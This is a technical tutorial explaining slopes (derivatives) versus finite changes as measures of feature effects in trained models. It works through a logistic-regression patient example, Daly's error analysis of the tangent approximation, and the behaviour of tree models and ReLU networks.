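# Finite Differences and Derivatives as Explanations of a Trained Model

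## Slopes, finite changes and feature effects

A feature effect is the direction and size of the change in a model's prediction when one or more features change. A feature is any input that the model uses, such as a patient's age or the outside temperature. In a linear regression, the effect can be read directly from the feature's coefficient, because each one-unit increase adds that amount to the prediction in every case. Most other models, such as neural networks and random forests (averages over many decision trees), have no such coefficient. Their feature effects depend on the feature's starting value and the size of the change, and often on the values of other features.

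Analysts report feature effects in two ways. The slope is the rate at which the prediction changes for a vanishingly small change in the feature. The finite change is the difference between the predictions before and after the feature moves by a stated amount. The names for these quantities vary between fields. Arel-Bundock (2026) notes in the *Slopes* chapter of *Model to Meaning* that economists and political scientists tend to call the slope a "marginal effect", while others call it a trend, a velocity or a partial effect, and some use "slope" for the raw regression coefficient. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) use "forward marginal effect" for the finite change in *fmeffects*, a paper on software for explaining models. A table headed "marginal effects" may therefore contain either quantity.

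### The prediction function and a running example

Both quantities are based on the prediction function f, which is the trained model treated as a function from feature values x to a prediction f(x). For a regression model, f(x) might be the predicted number of bicycles that a rental firm will hire out tomorrow. For a classifier, Löwe and colleagues take f(x) to be the score or probability of one chosen class. Because training is over, f is fixed, and anyone who can query the model can compare its predictions at different feature values.

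A logistic regression that predicts a patient's risk of some illness works on the scale of log-odds. The odds for a probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, which uses logistic regression to relate doctors' exam results to later sanctions, gives the usual reason for using this scale. A straight line fitted directly to probabilities can go below 0 or above 1. Log-odds can take any real value, so a straight line on that scale always corresponds to valid probabilities.

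Suppose that the model gives one patient a risk of 10%. The odds are 1/9 and the log-odds are −2.197. One feature adds 1 to the log-odds per unit, and the other features keep their values throughout. Counting that feature from the patient's present value, so that x = 0 today, the prediction function is

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.197 − x)).

This model is a straight line on the log-odds scale and an S-shaped curve on the probability scale, which is the scale a doctor or patient will want. The feature's effect on the probability is therefore not constant.

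### The slope and the tangent

The slope at a point x is the derivative of f there:

f′(x) = the limit of [f(x + h) − f(x)] / h as h shrinks to zero.

When f has several features, the slope with respect to one of them is the partial derivative, with the others held fixed. For a logistic model, this slope is β × p × (1 − p), where β is the feature's coefficient on the log-odds scale. For the patient, this gives 1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the risk is rising at 9 percentage points per unit of the feature.

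"Per unit" here expresses a rate and does not imply a change of a full unit, just as a speed in kilometres per hour does not imply a journey of an hour. *A novel investigation of the influence of corporate governance*, a study of firms' credit ratings, derives the same formula but describes the result as the direct impact of a unit change in the variable. In the running example, the slope is 9 points per unit, but a full unit raises the risk by 13.2 points.

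The tangent at x is the straight line that meets the curve there with the same slope. Its height after a step h is f(x) + f′(x) × h. The patient's tangent starts at 10%, rises 9 percentage points per unit and reaches 28% after two units, well below the model's prediction at that value.

A slope can vary from point to point, so a report of a slope is incomplete without the point where it was calculated. Arel-Bundock fits a logistic model with a coefficient of about 0.5 to a million simulated cases. The coefficient is the same everywhere, but the slope of the predicted probability is 0.014 at X = −5, 0.098 at X = 0 and 0.009 at X = 10. The slope with respect to one feature can also depend on the values of the others. In a second model, of whether people travelled to a test centre to learn their HIV status, the slope with respect to distance is −0.069 for a person at distance 1 who was offered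 money to go, and −0.024 for a person with average or typical values on every feature.

Derivatives also require a feature that can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so there is no derivative with respect to a change from "dry" to "rain".

### The finite change and the secant

The finite change is

f(x + h) − f(x),

where h is the step, the stated amount by which the feature moves. Let the patient's feature rise by two units. The log-odds go from −2.197 to −0.197, the predicted risk goes from 10% to 45.1%, and the finite change is 35.1 points. This figure involves no approximation, since it is simply one output of the model minus another. A step may also be negative. Two units down take the risk from 10% to 1.5%, a finite change of −8.5 points, so in this model the same distance counts for about four times as much upwards as downwards.

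The definition also covers changes to several features at once, in which case h is a list of steps, one for each feature. For a categorical feature, Löwe and colleagues replace the observed category with another and subtract the original prediction from the new one. Their main example is a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. For one day recorded at 8 °C, raising the temperature by 5 degrees while keeping all other features fixed adds 2,699 rentals to the prediction.

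The secant is the straight line through the two endpoints of a finite change. Its slope, the secant slope, is the finite change divided by the step:

[f(x + h) − f(x)] / h.

For the patient this is 35.1 / 2, or 17.5 points per unit, nearly double the slope at the starting point.

So far the step has run forward from the observed value. Mathematicians distinguish this forward difference from two relatives, shown here for the patient with h = 1. (Some texts define the central difference with half a step on each side.)

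| Difference | Formula | Value | Divided by the distance between endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | f(x + h) − f(x) | 13.2 points | 13.2 points per unit |
| Backward | f(x) − f(x − h) | 6.1 points | 6.1 points per unit |
| Central | f(x + h) − f(x − h) | 19.3 points | 9.6 points per unit |

The central difference comes closest to the slope of 9 because the overshoot on one side and the undershoot on the other largely cancel. But it is arguably the least useful of the three as an explanation, because both of its endpoints are values the patient does not have. The forward difference starts from the patient's actual value, so from here on an unqualified "finite change" means the forward difference.

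### The secant slope as an average of slopes

The patient now has two rates, 9 and 17.5 points per unit. They do not conflict, because the secant slope is the average of the curve's slopes along the step.

To see why, we can cut the two-unit step into many short pieces of equal width. The finite change over the whole step is the sum of the changes over the pieces, because each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The curve is almost straight over a short piece, so the change is close to the slope at the start of the piece times its width. The slopes along the patient's step are as follows.

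| Units moved | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 10.0% | 15.5% | 23.2% | 33.2% | 45.1% |
| Slope (points per unit) | 9.0 | 13.1 | 17.8 | 22.2 | 24.8 |

With four pieces, the average of the four starting slopes is 15.5. With a hundred pieces it is 17.5 to one decimal place. In the limit the sum becomes an integral and the approximation becomes exact:

[f(x + h) − f(x)] / h = ∫₀¹ f′(x + t·h) dt,

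where t is the fraction of the step completed. The right-hand side is the mean of the slope over the step.

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it holds for steps in several features at once. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states it for any continuously differentiable function. The gradient, i.e., the list of partial derivatives, takes the place of the single slope, and each partial derivative is multiplied by the step in its own feature:

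f(x + h) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + t·h) · h dt.

A well-known method for explaining neural networks rests on this identity. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which integrates the partial derivatives along the straight line from a baseline input to the actual input and gives each feature its part of the integral. The parts add up exactly to the finite change in the model's output between the two inputs, a property called completeness. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that the parts still add up to this change along a curved path, but features with identical roles may then receive different shares. For example, if two features both rise from 0 to 1, their product rises by 1. Along the straight line, each feature receives half of this change. If the first feature moves to 1 before the second one starts,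 the second receives all of it, because the product stays at zero during the first move.

### The mean value theorem

An average of slopes need not, on the face of it, be a slope that the curve has anywhere. For a smooth curve it is. The mean value theorem, which Cauchy proved in its modern form in 1823, applies to any function that is continuous over the step and differentiable inside it. For such a function there is at least one point ξ between the endpoints with

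f′(ξ) = [f(x + h) − f(x)] / h.

Geometrically, the tangent at ξ is parallel to the secant. If the slope varies continuously, it must equal its average somewhere, because it cannot be above the average everywhere or below it everywhere. The patient's slope rises from 9 to 24.8, so it must pass through its average of 17.5.

The slope of f equals its average over the step at 0.97 units from the start, where the risk is 22.7%. Finding that point required the formula for f. Someone with only the two predictions, 10% and 45.1%, would know that such a point exists but not where it is. On the parabola y = x² it is always the midpoint of the step, but on other curves it may be close to either end, and there may be several such points.

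The mean value theorem is useful where small steps are not available. *Using waveform types, discrete Sobolev distances, and trend compatibility* (2026) groups short clinical time series, such as the response curves from glucose tolerance tests, by their shape. If the underlying curve is smooth, the difference between two neighbouring readings equals the spacing times the derivative at some unknown moment between them. It does not give the derivative at the earlier reading, because the readings are taken at a few fixed times and the spacing cannot shrink towards zero. The smoothness condition also matters for trained models. The theorem does not cover the predictions of a decision tree, because they change in jumps.

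If f is a straight line, f(x) = a + b·x, the slope is b at every point, the tangent and the secant are the same line, and the finite change is b × h whether the feature increases or decreases. The running example is linear on the log-odds scale, where two more units add exactly 2. The finite change differs from the slope times h only on the probability scale.

### Two uses of a finite difference

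The expression f(x + h) − f(x) has two quite different jobs, and software often offers both under neighbouring names.

In numerical analysis, a finite difference is a way to approximate a derivative. The method divides the change in the prediction by the step, which is as small as the computer's arithmetic comfortably allows. For the patient, the quotient is 17.5 points per unit with a step of 2, 13.2 with a step of 1, 9.37 with a step of 0.1 and 9.04 with a step of 0.01, approaching the slope of 9. A rise of 0.01 in the patient's feature is of no interest in itself. Arel-Bundock's *marginaleffects* package for R works this way. According to the manual page for its slopes function, the default step is 0.0001 times the feature's range. If the patient's feature ranged over 10 units in the data, the step would be 0.001. The user can change the step to avoid numerical problems, but the result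 is still a slope and should barely depend on the setting.

A finite difference used as an explanation in its own right needs a step that is meaningful to the reader, such as 5 degrees of temperature or two units of the patient's feature. The analyst does not shrink this step and need not divide by it. The *marginaleffects* package has a separate function, `comparisons`, for such contrasts. Bambi, a Python library for Bayesian regression, also distinguishes slopes from comparisons in its documentation. Its slopes, unlike its comparisons, compare a value with that value plus a tiny epsilon.

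As an estimate of the slope at 10% risk, which is 9, the figure of 17.5 is poor, and a smaller step will improve it. But 35.1 points is exactly how much the model's prediction changes after two more units, and a smaller step would measure a different change.

### Describing the model and describing the world

Slopes and finite changes are both facts about f. Two more units raise the patient's predicted risk by 35.1 points, whatever causes the illness. The claim that two more units would make the patient more likely to fall ill is about the world, and it needs causal assumptions that the model does not supply. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), which examines business research, finds that applied papers typically move from claims about the model to claims about the world without marking the shift. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports similar wording in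 published work that uses attribution methods, which assign each feature a share of a prediction, and argues that a causal reading requires a separate, explicit causal model.

In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the familiar example of ice cream and drowning. In a model trained on such data, raising ice cream sales raises the predicted number of drownings, although ice cream does not cause drowning. The bicycle model of Löwe and colleagues has a less obvious version of the problem. Lowering humidity by 10 percentage points adds 108 predicted rentals a day on average, but temperature influences both humidity and people's willingness to cycle, so some or all of the 108 may be due to temperature. Causation may also run from the outcome to the feature. The rental firm can still use the figure to decide how many bicycles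 to have ready, because that requires good predictions, not knowledge of causes.

Cheng and colleagues also set out when a causal reading is legitimate. They consider features with two values and average the finite change from 0 to 1 over a dataset. They prove that this average differs from zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, on four conditions:

- the dependencies in the data match those of the underlying causal structure
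- the model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data precisely
- there are no unobserved variables
- none of the features is itself a consequence of the outcome.

These conditions are demanding, and a model trained on a finite sample will meet the second only approximately. The theorem also concerns only whether the average is zero, so it does not by itself justify reading a figure such as 35.1 points as the effect of a treatment. Cheng and colleagues relax the third condition for hidden causes that have an observed parent or an observed direct effect among the features, but this allows some false positives. If a direct cause of the outcome has neither, they conclude that no causal reading is possible.

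## When to report a slope and when a finite change

A doctor may ask how much a patient's predicted risk would rise if blood pressure went up by 10 mmHg. The doctor has specified a step, so the answer is a finite change. A researcher may instead ask how strongly small errors in the blood pressure reading affect the prediction. No particular step matters here, so the answer is the slope, which applies to small errors in either direction. Confusion arises when a reader takes a slope as the answer to the doctor's question.

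Norton and Dowd (2018), in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, use "marginal effect" for the effect of a tiny change in a continuous feature and "incremental effect" for the change in probability when a binary feature switches from 0 to 1. They see no single right way to report a model of a yes-or-no outcome, because the choice depends on the research question.

A finite change is the natural choice for a binary feature, because such a feature cannot move by a small amount. The teaching handout *Marginal Effects for Continuous Variables* (Williams, 2021) fits a logistic regression to data on 32 students. The model's features include attendance at a new type of class, which is binary, and grade point average, which is continuous and so allows either a slope or a finite change. The rest of this section mostly concerns continuous features.

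### The step needed to interpret a slope

A slope can be calculated without choosing a step, but interpreting it as an effect requires one. To turn "9 points per unit" into a change in risk, the reader must multiply it by a number of units, and the result lies on the tangent, not on the model's curve. This is the main argument for finite changes in machine learning. *Marginal Effects*, a set of lecture slides that draws on work by Scholbeck, explains that the tangent overshoots or undershoots a curved function, whereas the finite change is exact for any model. It is easy to draw a curve on which the tangent's error over one unit is almost as large as the true change.

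The patient from the previous section has a predicted risk of 10% and a slope of 9 points per unit. The table compares the tangent with the model for several steps.

| Step (units) | Change along the tangent (points) | Change in the model's prediction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −18.0 | −8.5 |
| −1 | −9.0 | −6.1 |
| +0.1 | +0.90 | +0.94 |
| +1 | +9.0 | +13.2 |
| +2 | +18.0 | +35.1 |

The tangent gives about half the true change for a two-unit increase and more than twice the true change for a two-unit decrease, where it also puts the patient's risk at an impossible −8%. Analysts use logistic regression partly to avoid probabilities below zero, but multiplying a slope by a large step can still produce them.

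Gelman and Pardoe make the same point with a hypothetical logistic model in *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components*. Their "predictive comparison" is the secant slope. In their example, the expected outcome rises from about 0.1 to about 0.3 as an input rises from 0 to 1, so the secant slope is about 0.2. The tangent slope at 0 is only about 0.1.

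Gelman and Pardoe add that the tangent still underestimates the change if it touches the curve halfway along the step. The gap is small: with endpoints of 0.1 and 0.3, the slope at the midpoint is 0.198, compared with an actual change of 0.2. But the midpoint depends on the step, so a slope measured there does too. Gelman and Pardoe conclude that slopes are useful summaries for small changes in an input and less useful for larger ones.

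*Marginal Effects* is stricter, recommending slopes only for linear functions or for analytic convenience, and finite changes for every non-linear model. That seems too strict for a slightly curved model, where the two quantities nearly agree. How much curvature is acceptable depends on the step size, as the sections below on the tangent's error show.

### A dispute in sociology

Sociologists argued over this choice in the early 1990s, when logistic regression was becoming their standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Pampel writes in the introductory textbook *Logistic Regression* that analysts disagreed over whether a single slope of the probability was worth calculating, and cites papers by Alfred DeMaris (1990, 1993) and Dennis Roncek (1993). Critics considered such a slope misleading and little better than fitting a straight line to the probabilities. Pampel thinks the slope can supplement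 other interpretations because researchers tend to think in probabilities.

Gelman and Pardoe credit DeMaris (1993) with observing that the slope of a logistic curve is not the same as the change over a one-unit step. They cite Roncek (1991) both for using slopes and for switching a binary input from 0 to 1 and comparing the predictions.

In *A Tutorial in Logistic Regression*, DeMaris (1995) preferred a third quantity, the odds ratio. In a logistic model, adding one unit to a feature with coefficient b multiplies the odds by e^b. This factor is the same at every starting point and exact for a one-unit step, so it avoids the tangent's approximation error. DeMaris applies it to 1,601 respondents in an American survey of happiness. In the simplest model, the odds of being unhappy are about 3.5 times as large for widowed people as for married people.

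DeMaris warns that an odds ratio of 3.5 does not mean widowed people are 3.5 times as likely as married people to be unhappy. The model's coefficients give a probability of unhappiness of 7.1% for married people and 21.0% for widowed people, so the ratio of probabilities is about 3.0 and the finite change is 13.9 percentage points. Both depend on the starting probability as well as the odds ratio. A reader who wants to know how many more people in a hundred are unhappy needs the finite change.

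The difference between a slope and a finite change also appears on the scale of odds. Roncek and Swatt (2006), in *For Those Who Like Odds*, propose multiplying a logit coefficient by 100 to get the percentage change in the odds for one more unit. DeMaris's exact formula for the same quantity is 100 × (e^b − 1). The two nearly agree for a small coefficient such as b = 0.13, where they give 13% and 14%. But in DeMaris's model of unhappiness, self-rated health, measured in four steps from poor to excellent, has a coefficient of −0.823. The exact formula gives a 56% reduction in the odds for each step up, while Roncek and Swatt's rule gives 82%. For two steps up, the rule gives a reduction of 165%, which is impossible because odds cannot fall by more than 100%.

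This is because 100 × b is the slope of the odds as a percentage of their current value. It is exact as a rate, just as 9 points per unit is exact for the patient. The distinction between a rate and the result of a full step matters for odds as well as for probabilities.

### The case for slopes

Despite these problems, slopes have real advantages, and none of them depends on misreading a slope as a one-unit change.

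A slope does not depend on the analyst's choice of step. Two analysts who examine the same patient with the same model will both report 9 points per unit. If they report finite changes over different steps, one may write 13.2 points and the other 35.1, and a reader who overlooks the steps will think they disagree. Slopes also convert exactly between units. The slope per gram is 1,000 times the slope per milligram, but the finite change for a gram is generally not 1,000 times the finite change for a milligram. *Marginal Effects* likewise states that halving the step of a finite change does not halve the effect.

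Slopes also take little computation when a model has many features. In a logistic model, one prediction p is enough to calculate all of them, because each slope is p × (1 − p) times the feature's coefficient. In a neural network, backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates derivatives during training, finds the slopes for all inputs in a single backward pass, which typically takes about as much computation as a few predictions. Finite changes need a further prediction for every feature and every step. *Marginal Effects* rightly says that they take little computation for one question about one case, which needs only two predictions. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so changing each one separately takes more than 150,000 predictions. Researchers who study the inside of language models use slopes for the same reason.

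For small steps, slopes in different features can simply be added:

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + f₁′(x) × h₁ + f₂′(x) × h₂ + …

Here f₁′ is the slope with respect to the first feature and h₁ is the step in that feature, and so on. One list of slopes is therefore enough to estimate the effect of any combination of small steps. Suppose the patient's model has a second feature, also with a coefficient of 1. If both features rise by 0.1, the slopes give an estimated increase of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 points, and the model's output actually increases by 1.95 points.

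Finite changes do not add up this way. Increasing either feature by one unit raises the risk by 13.2 points, but increasing both by one unit raises it by 35.1 points rather than 26.4. *Marginal Effects* gives a hypothetical clinical example with the same structure. Raising a patient's blood pressure by 10 mmHg adds 3 percentage points to the predicted risk of a heart attack, and also raising LDL cholesterol by 15 mg/dL brings the total increase to 4.1 points. The extra 1.1 points are the effect of raising cholesterol at the higher blood pressure. Finding its effect at the original blood pressure requires another prediction.

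Slopes are additive because they describe the tangent, however, so their sum may not approximate the model's change over a large step. For a full-unit step in both features, the slopes add up to 18 points, about half of the model's 35.1-point change.

Slopes can also set limits on finite changes. *Predicted Change for a Continuous Explanatory Variable*, a set of course notes on logistic regression, describes the "divide by 4 rule". The slope of the probability is the coefficient times p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where p × (1 − p) equals 0.25, so the slope cannot exceed a quarter of the coefficient. The same limit applies to finite changes because the secant slope is an average of the slopes across the step. For a coefficient of 1, the risk cannot change by more than 25 percentage points per unit, for any starting point or step size.

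The same notes defend the common practice of reading a slope as the change for one more unit. Their example is a model of 80,887 fourth-down decisions in American college football, where a team must either kick the ball away or try to gain the remaining yards. The average slope of the probability of trying, per yard needed, and the average change for one more yard are both −0.0244. They match because a yard is a small part of the feature's range and moves the log-odds by only 0.21. The notes warn that the approximation becomes poor when one unit is a large part of the range, as when the feature is a proportion between 0 and 1.

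The slope and the finite change can agree more closely on average than in individual cases. For a team with a predicted 10% chance of trying, the slope is −1.92 points per yard, while one more yard changes the prediction by −1.76 points. The slope overstates the drop by 9%, though that is only 0.16 points. Whether the difference matters depends on how the figure will be used.

### Greene's claim and Daly's test

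The econometrician William Greene made a more general claim for slopes in a widely used textbook. According to Daly's *Approximating the marginal effect of discrete regressors in logit models*, Greene wrote that the slope's approximation to the change for a full step is "often surprisingly accurate" in models of binary outcomes. Greene supported this with one fitted model and had in mind cases where all features are at their sample averages. Daly asks why the slope should approximate the change so well when the model is curved, and works out when it does so in a logit model (another name for a logistic regression).

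Let p be the predicted probability before the step, and let z be the change in log-odds that the step produces, i.e., the coefficient times the step. The tangent's estimate of the change in probability is

p × (1 − p) × z.

To find the exact change, note that the step multiplies the odds by e^z. The new probability is therefore p × e^z / [1 + p × (e^z − 1)]. Subtracting p gives

exact change = p × (1 − p) × (e^z − 1) / [1 + p × (e^z − 1)].

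Dividing the tangent's estimate by the exact change and subtracting 1 gives the proportionate error:

E = z / (e^z − 1) − 1 + p × z.

The factor p × (1 − p) has cancelled. The error depends only on the starting probability and the change in log-odds, so the same formula covers every feature in every logit model. A negative E means the tangent understates the size of the change. For the patient, p is 0.1. With z = 2, E is −0.49, so the tangent understates the change by 49%. With z = −2, E is 1.11, so the tangent overstates the change by 111%.

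Daly calculates which changes in log-odds keep the tangent within 5% of the truth.

| Starting probability | Changes in log-odds for which the tangent is within 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.12 to 0.13, and 9.49 to 10.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 to 0.18, and 4.50 to 5.09 |
| 0.3 | −0.23 to 0.28, and 2.33 to 2.96 |
| 0.4 | −0.38 to 1.64 |
| 0.5 | −0.78 to 0.78 |

The ranges for starting probabilities above 0.5 are mirror images of those below it. At 0.9, for example, they run from −0.13 to 0.12 and from −10.50 to −9.49.

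The ranges around zero exist because the tangent is accurate for small steps. When z is small, E is approximately (p − 0.5) × z + z²/12. At p = 0.5, where the logistic curve is nearly straight, the first term disappears, and the error reaches about 5% only when the log-odds change by 0.78, which takes a probability from 50% to about 69%. At p = 0.1 the first term dominates and the error grows quickly, so the tangent is within 5% only if the risk stays between about 9.0% and 11.2%.

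The tangent is accurate in the range near 10 units only by coincidence. Ten units would raise the patient's risk from 10% to 99.96%, which is almost exactly the 9 × 10 = 90 points that the tangent predicts. Between the two ranges, the curve rises well above the tangent and then flattens out near 100%, while the tangent keeps climbing until it meets the curve. At a step of about three units, the tangent accounts for less than half of the change. An analyst who checked only the ten-unit step would wrongly conclude that the slope describes this model well.

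A milder version of this accident occurs in real data. In Williams's model, a student with average values on every feature has a 25.3% predicted probability of success, and the slope with respect to grade point average is 53.4 percentage points per grade point. A full grade point raises the prediction by 59.8 percentage points, so the slope underestimates the change by 11%. For half a grade point, the slope gives 26.7 percentage points and the model gives 32.9, an underestimate of 19%. The relative error is smaller for the full point because the curve has begun to flatten by then. Williams also notes that the full step is impossible, because the student's average is 3.12 and the scale ends at 4.

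The slope's accuracy can also differ between features of one model. Pampel discusses a study of whether 922 women who headed households took part in the labour force. The coefficient for years employed is 0.13, and the coefficient for dropping out of high school is −1.29. At the sample's average probability of 83%, one more year of employment raises the prediction by 1.76 percentage points, and the slope gives an estimate of 1.83. But for a woman who dropped out of high school rather than attending some college, the prediction falls by 25.7 points, and the slope gives an estimate of only 18.2. Checking the slope's accuracy for years employed would therefore not reveal the error for education.

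Daly also considers the cases that suit Greene's claim best. In these cases, the starting probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and a binary feature changes the log-odds by at most 1.1 in either direction, roughly the difference between probabilities of 50% and 75%. If all such combinations are equally common, the tangent is within 5% about half the time. Daly concludes that the approximation is risky and that analysts should calculate the exact change, which takes little effort.

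The figure of one half depends on the assumption that all combinations are equally common, which Daly offers as speculation, and on the strict limit of 5%. A limit of 20% would widen the range around zero at p = 0.1 to between −0.46 and 0.57. Greene's example was a probit model, which uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic, and Daly extends the conclusion to such models only by analogy. Even so, the analysis explains Greene's observation. Slopes are accurate near the middle of the probability scale and for features with modest effects, and many textbook examples have both properties.

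The tangent always gives equal and opposite results for equal steps up and down. This symmetry is correct only at a starting probability of exactly 0.5, where the logistic curve is symmetrical, so Daly goes slightly too far in calling it incorrect in every case. For the patient at 10%, the true asymmetry is large.

### A general bound on the tangent's error

Daly's formula applies only to logit models. For any smooth prediction function, a bound on the tangent's error follows from the step size and a limit on the curvature (the second derivative f″, which measures how fast the slope changes).

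Suppose that f″ is never larger than M in size anywhere along the step. After a distance s, the slope can then differ from its starting value by at most M × s. The finite change is the integral of the slopes along the step, and the tangent replaces all of them with the slope at the start. The tangent's error is therefore at most the integral of M × s from 0 to the full length of the step:

|f(x + h) − f(x) − f′(x) × h| ≤ M × h² / 2.

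The bound on the tangent's error is proportional to the square of the step, so halving the step cuts the bound to a quarter. The finite change shrinks roughly in proportion to the step, so for small steps the tangent's error is negligible even compared with the change.

For a logistic model with coefficient β, the second derivative is β² × p × (1 − p) × (1 − 2p). Its maximum magnitude is about 0.096 × β², at probabilities of about 21% and 79%. The patient's coefficient is 1, and the two-unit step up passes through 21%, so the bound on the error is 0.096 × 4 / 2, or about 19.2 percentage points. The actual error is 17.1 points. For the two-unit step down, the risk never exceeds 10%, so the second derivative is at most 0.072. The bound is 14.4 points, and the actual error is 9.5.

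The bound also gives a quick check for any logistic model. If a step changes the log-odds by less than about 0.45, the tangent's error is below one percentage point, whatever the starting probability. This limit is much wider than Daly's range of −0.12 to 0.13 at a starting probability of 0.1, because it applies to the error in percentage points rather than as a share of the change. For a patient with a risk of 1%, a step of 0.45 in log-odds raises the risk by about 0.56 points, while the tangent gives about 0.45. The error is only about 0.11 points, but that is a fifth of the change. A hospital estimating how many extra cases to expect among its patients may accept this error, but a researcher comparing the strength of two risk factors may not.

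An analyst can reduce the error by adding a curvature term, f″(x) × h² / 2, to the tangent estimate. *The Aggregate Impact of Explanatory Variables in Logit and Linear Probability Models* (Denk and Finkel, 1992) uses a polynomial expansion of this kind to calculate how probabilities across a population respond when the features change. For the patient, the term adds 14.4 points whether the feature rises or falls by two units. For the increase, the estimate goes from 18 to 32.4 points, close to the true 35.1. For the decrease, it goes from −18 to −3.6, which is closer to the model's −8.5 but still off by 4.9 points. That is too inaccurate to give a patient when one more prediction would supply the exact change.

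For most machine-learning models, M is unknown and harder to find than the finite change. The bound also fails for decision trees, whose predictions jump. So when a question concerns one case and one stated step, an analyst who can query the model gains almost nothing by using the slope. The slope is more useful when the question is about a rate, or when there are too many features to move one by one. With too many features, an analyst can calculate all the slopes, then calculate and report finite changes for the features with the largest slopes. But this can miss features that matter, because a feature may have a slope near zero at the patient's current value and still have a large effect over a realistic step.

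## Models whose slopes are zero, undefined or misleading

Software computes a slope either by automatic differentiation or by a difference quotient with a tiny step. Both work well on a smooth curve such as the patient's. On decision trees and some neural networks, even a correctly calculated slope can miss an effect that a larger step would show.

### How software calculates a slope

Automatic differentiation breaks the model's formula into elementary operations and applies the chain rule to each in turn. Computing the patient's risk, f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.197 − x)), takes four operations.

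| Operation | Value at x = 0 | Rate of change with x |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2.197 − x | 2.197 | −1 |
| b = e^a | 9 | b × (−1) = −9 |
| c = 1 + b | 10 | −9 |
| f = 1 / c | 0.1 | 9 / c² = 0.09 |

The last entry is the slope, 9 points per unit. Automatic differentiation uses no step, so its only error comes from rounding. Backpropagation applies the same chain rule from the output back to the inputs. But automatic differentiation needs access to the model's internal operations and a derivative for each of them.

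A difference quotient, [f(x + h) − f(x)] / h, needs only two predictions. Its first source of error is truncation, which occurs because the curve bends over the step, making the secant slope differ from the slope at the start. This error is at most M × h / 2, the earlier bound on the tangent's error divided by h. For the patient, M is about 0.072 near the start. A step of 0.1 gives an error of about 0.37 points per unit, and a step of 0.001 gives about 0.004.

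A smaller step reduces truncation error but increases rounding error. Computers store a limited number of digits, so each prediction may be off by some small amount δ, and dividing by a tiny h magnifies the discrepancy. The total error is at most about

M × h / 2 + 2δ / h.

Many neural networks use 32-bit numbers, which are about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ apart near 0.1. The correct slope is 9 points per unit, so a step of 10⁻⁸ should change the patient's risk by about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, much less than that gap. The computed change is therefore either zero or at least 7.5 × 10⁻⁹, and the quotient is either zero or at least 75 points per unit.

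The bound is smallest at h = 2 × √(δ / M). If rounding happens only when the prediction is stored, the best step for the patient is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.00000002 in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors accumulate over a long calculation, so the best step for a large model is usually bigger.

Marginal-effects software often uses the central difference divided by 2h, as Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) note in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*. The truncation error of this estimate shrinks with the square of the step. With a step of 0.1, the error for the patient is 0.007 points per unit instead of 0.37.

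### Tree-based models

A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a series of splits, such as "x is at least 5", and gives every case in a group the same prediction. The prediction therefore changes only at the splits, where it jumps. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees average or add up many trees, so their predictions are also piecewise constant. The slope of such a model is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

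Take a model that predicts 0 when x is below 5 and 10 otherwise, and a case at x = 4.9.

| Step | New value of x | Finite change | Difference quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.91 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5.1 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 10 | 10 |

All three finite changes are exact. The quotients of 50 and 10 are useless as estimates of the slope, which is 0 at x = 4.9. Once the step h crosses the jump, the quotient is 10 / h, so an analyst can make it almost any size up to 100 by choosing h.

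Slope software can return strange results for this model. If x runs from 0 to 10, the default step in *marginaleffects* is 0.001, so the slope would be 0 for almost every case and 10,000 for any case whose step crosses 5. In a sample of 1,000 cases drawn uniformly at random from that range, there is a 90% chance that no step crosses 5 and the average slope is 0. One crossing raises the average to 10. Neither average is close to the model's average rise of 1 per unit over the range.

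Löwe and colleagues therefore consider derivatives unsuitable for tree-based models, and their *fmeffects* package calculates finite changes instead. The *marginaleffects* guide to machine learning also uses finite changes in its example, a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. It calls the package's function for average comparisons rather than the one for average slopes.

Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate the advantage of finite differences with a decision tree fit to a curved relationship. At x = −2.5 the tree's slope is zero, but a one-unit step crosses a jump in the prediction and gives a non-zero change. They add that the spread of finite differences over many cases can indicate how many of the steps crossed a jump.

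A finite change can still miss a nearby jump. From x = 4.9, a step of 0.05 gives 0, but a step of 0.1 gives 10. Analysts should choose the step size to suit the question they are asking, because if they keep enlarging the step until the prediction changes, they will eventually find an effect in any tree that uses the feature.

### Kinks and saturation in neural networks

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns an input z into max(0, z). Its slope is 0 for negative z, 1 for positive z, and undefined at zero. If a network combines ReLUs with linear operations, its output has no jumps, but its slope can change abruptly.

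A one-feature example is

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The prediction rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 1, the slope is 1 from the left and 0 from the right, so there is no derivative. In common software, automatic differentiation still returns a slope of zero there, because it treats the slope of max(0, z) at z = 0 as zero.

At x = 2, the slope is zero, yet the prediction rises by 1 between x = 0 and x = 2. The prediction has saturated, meaning that small changes in the feature around x = 2 have no effect on it. The zero slope is correct as a rate, but it doesn't show that the feature had no part in the prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses this function to show that slopes violate a requirement it calls sensitivity. Sensitivity requires that if two inputs differ in only one feature and have different predictions, that feature receives a non-zero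 attribution.

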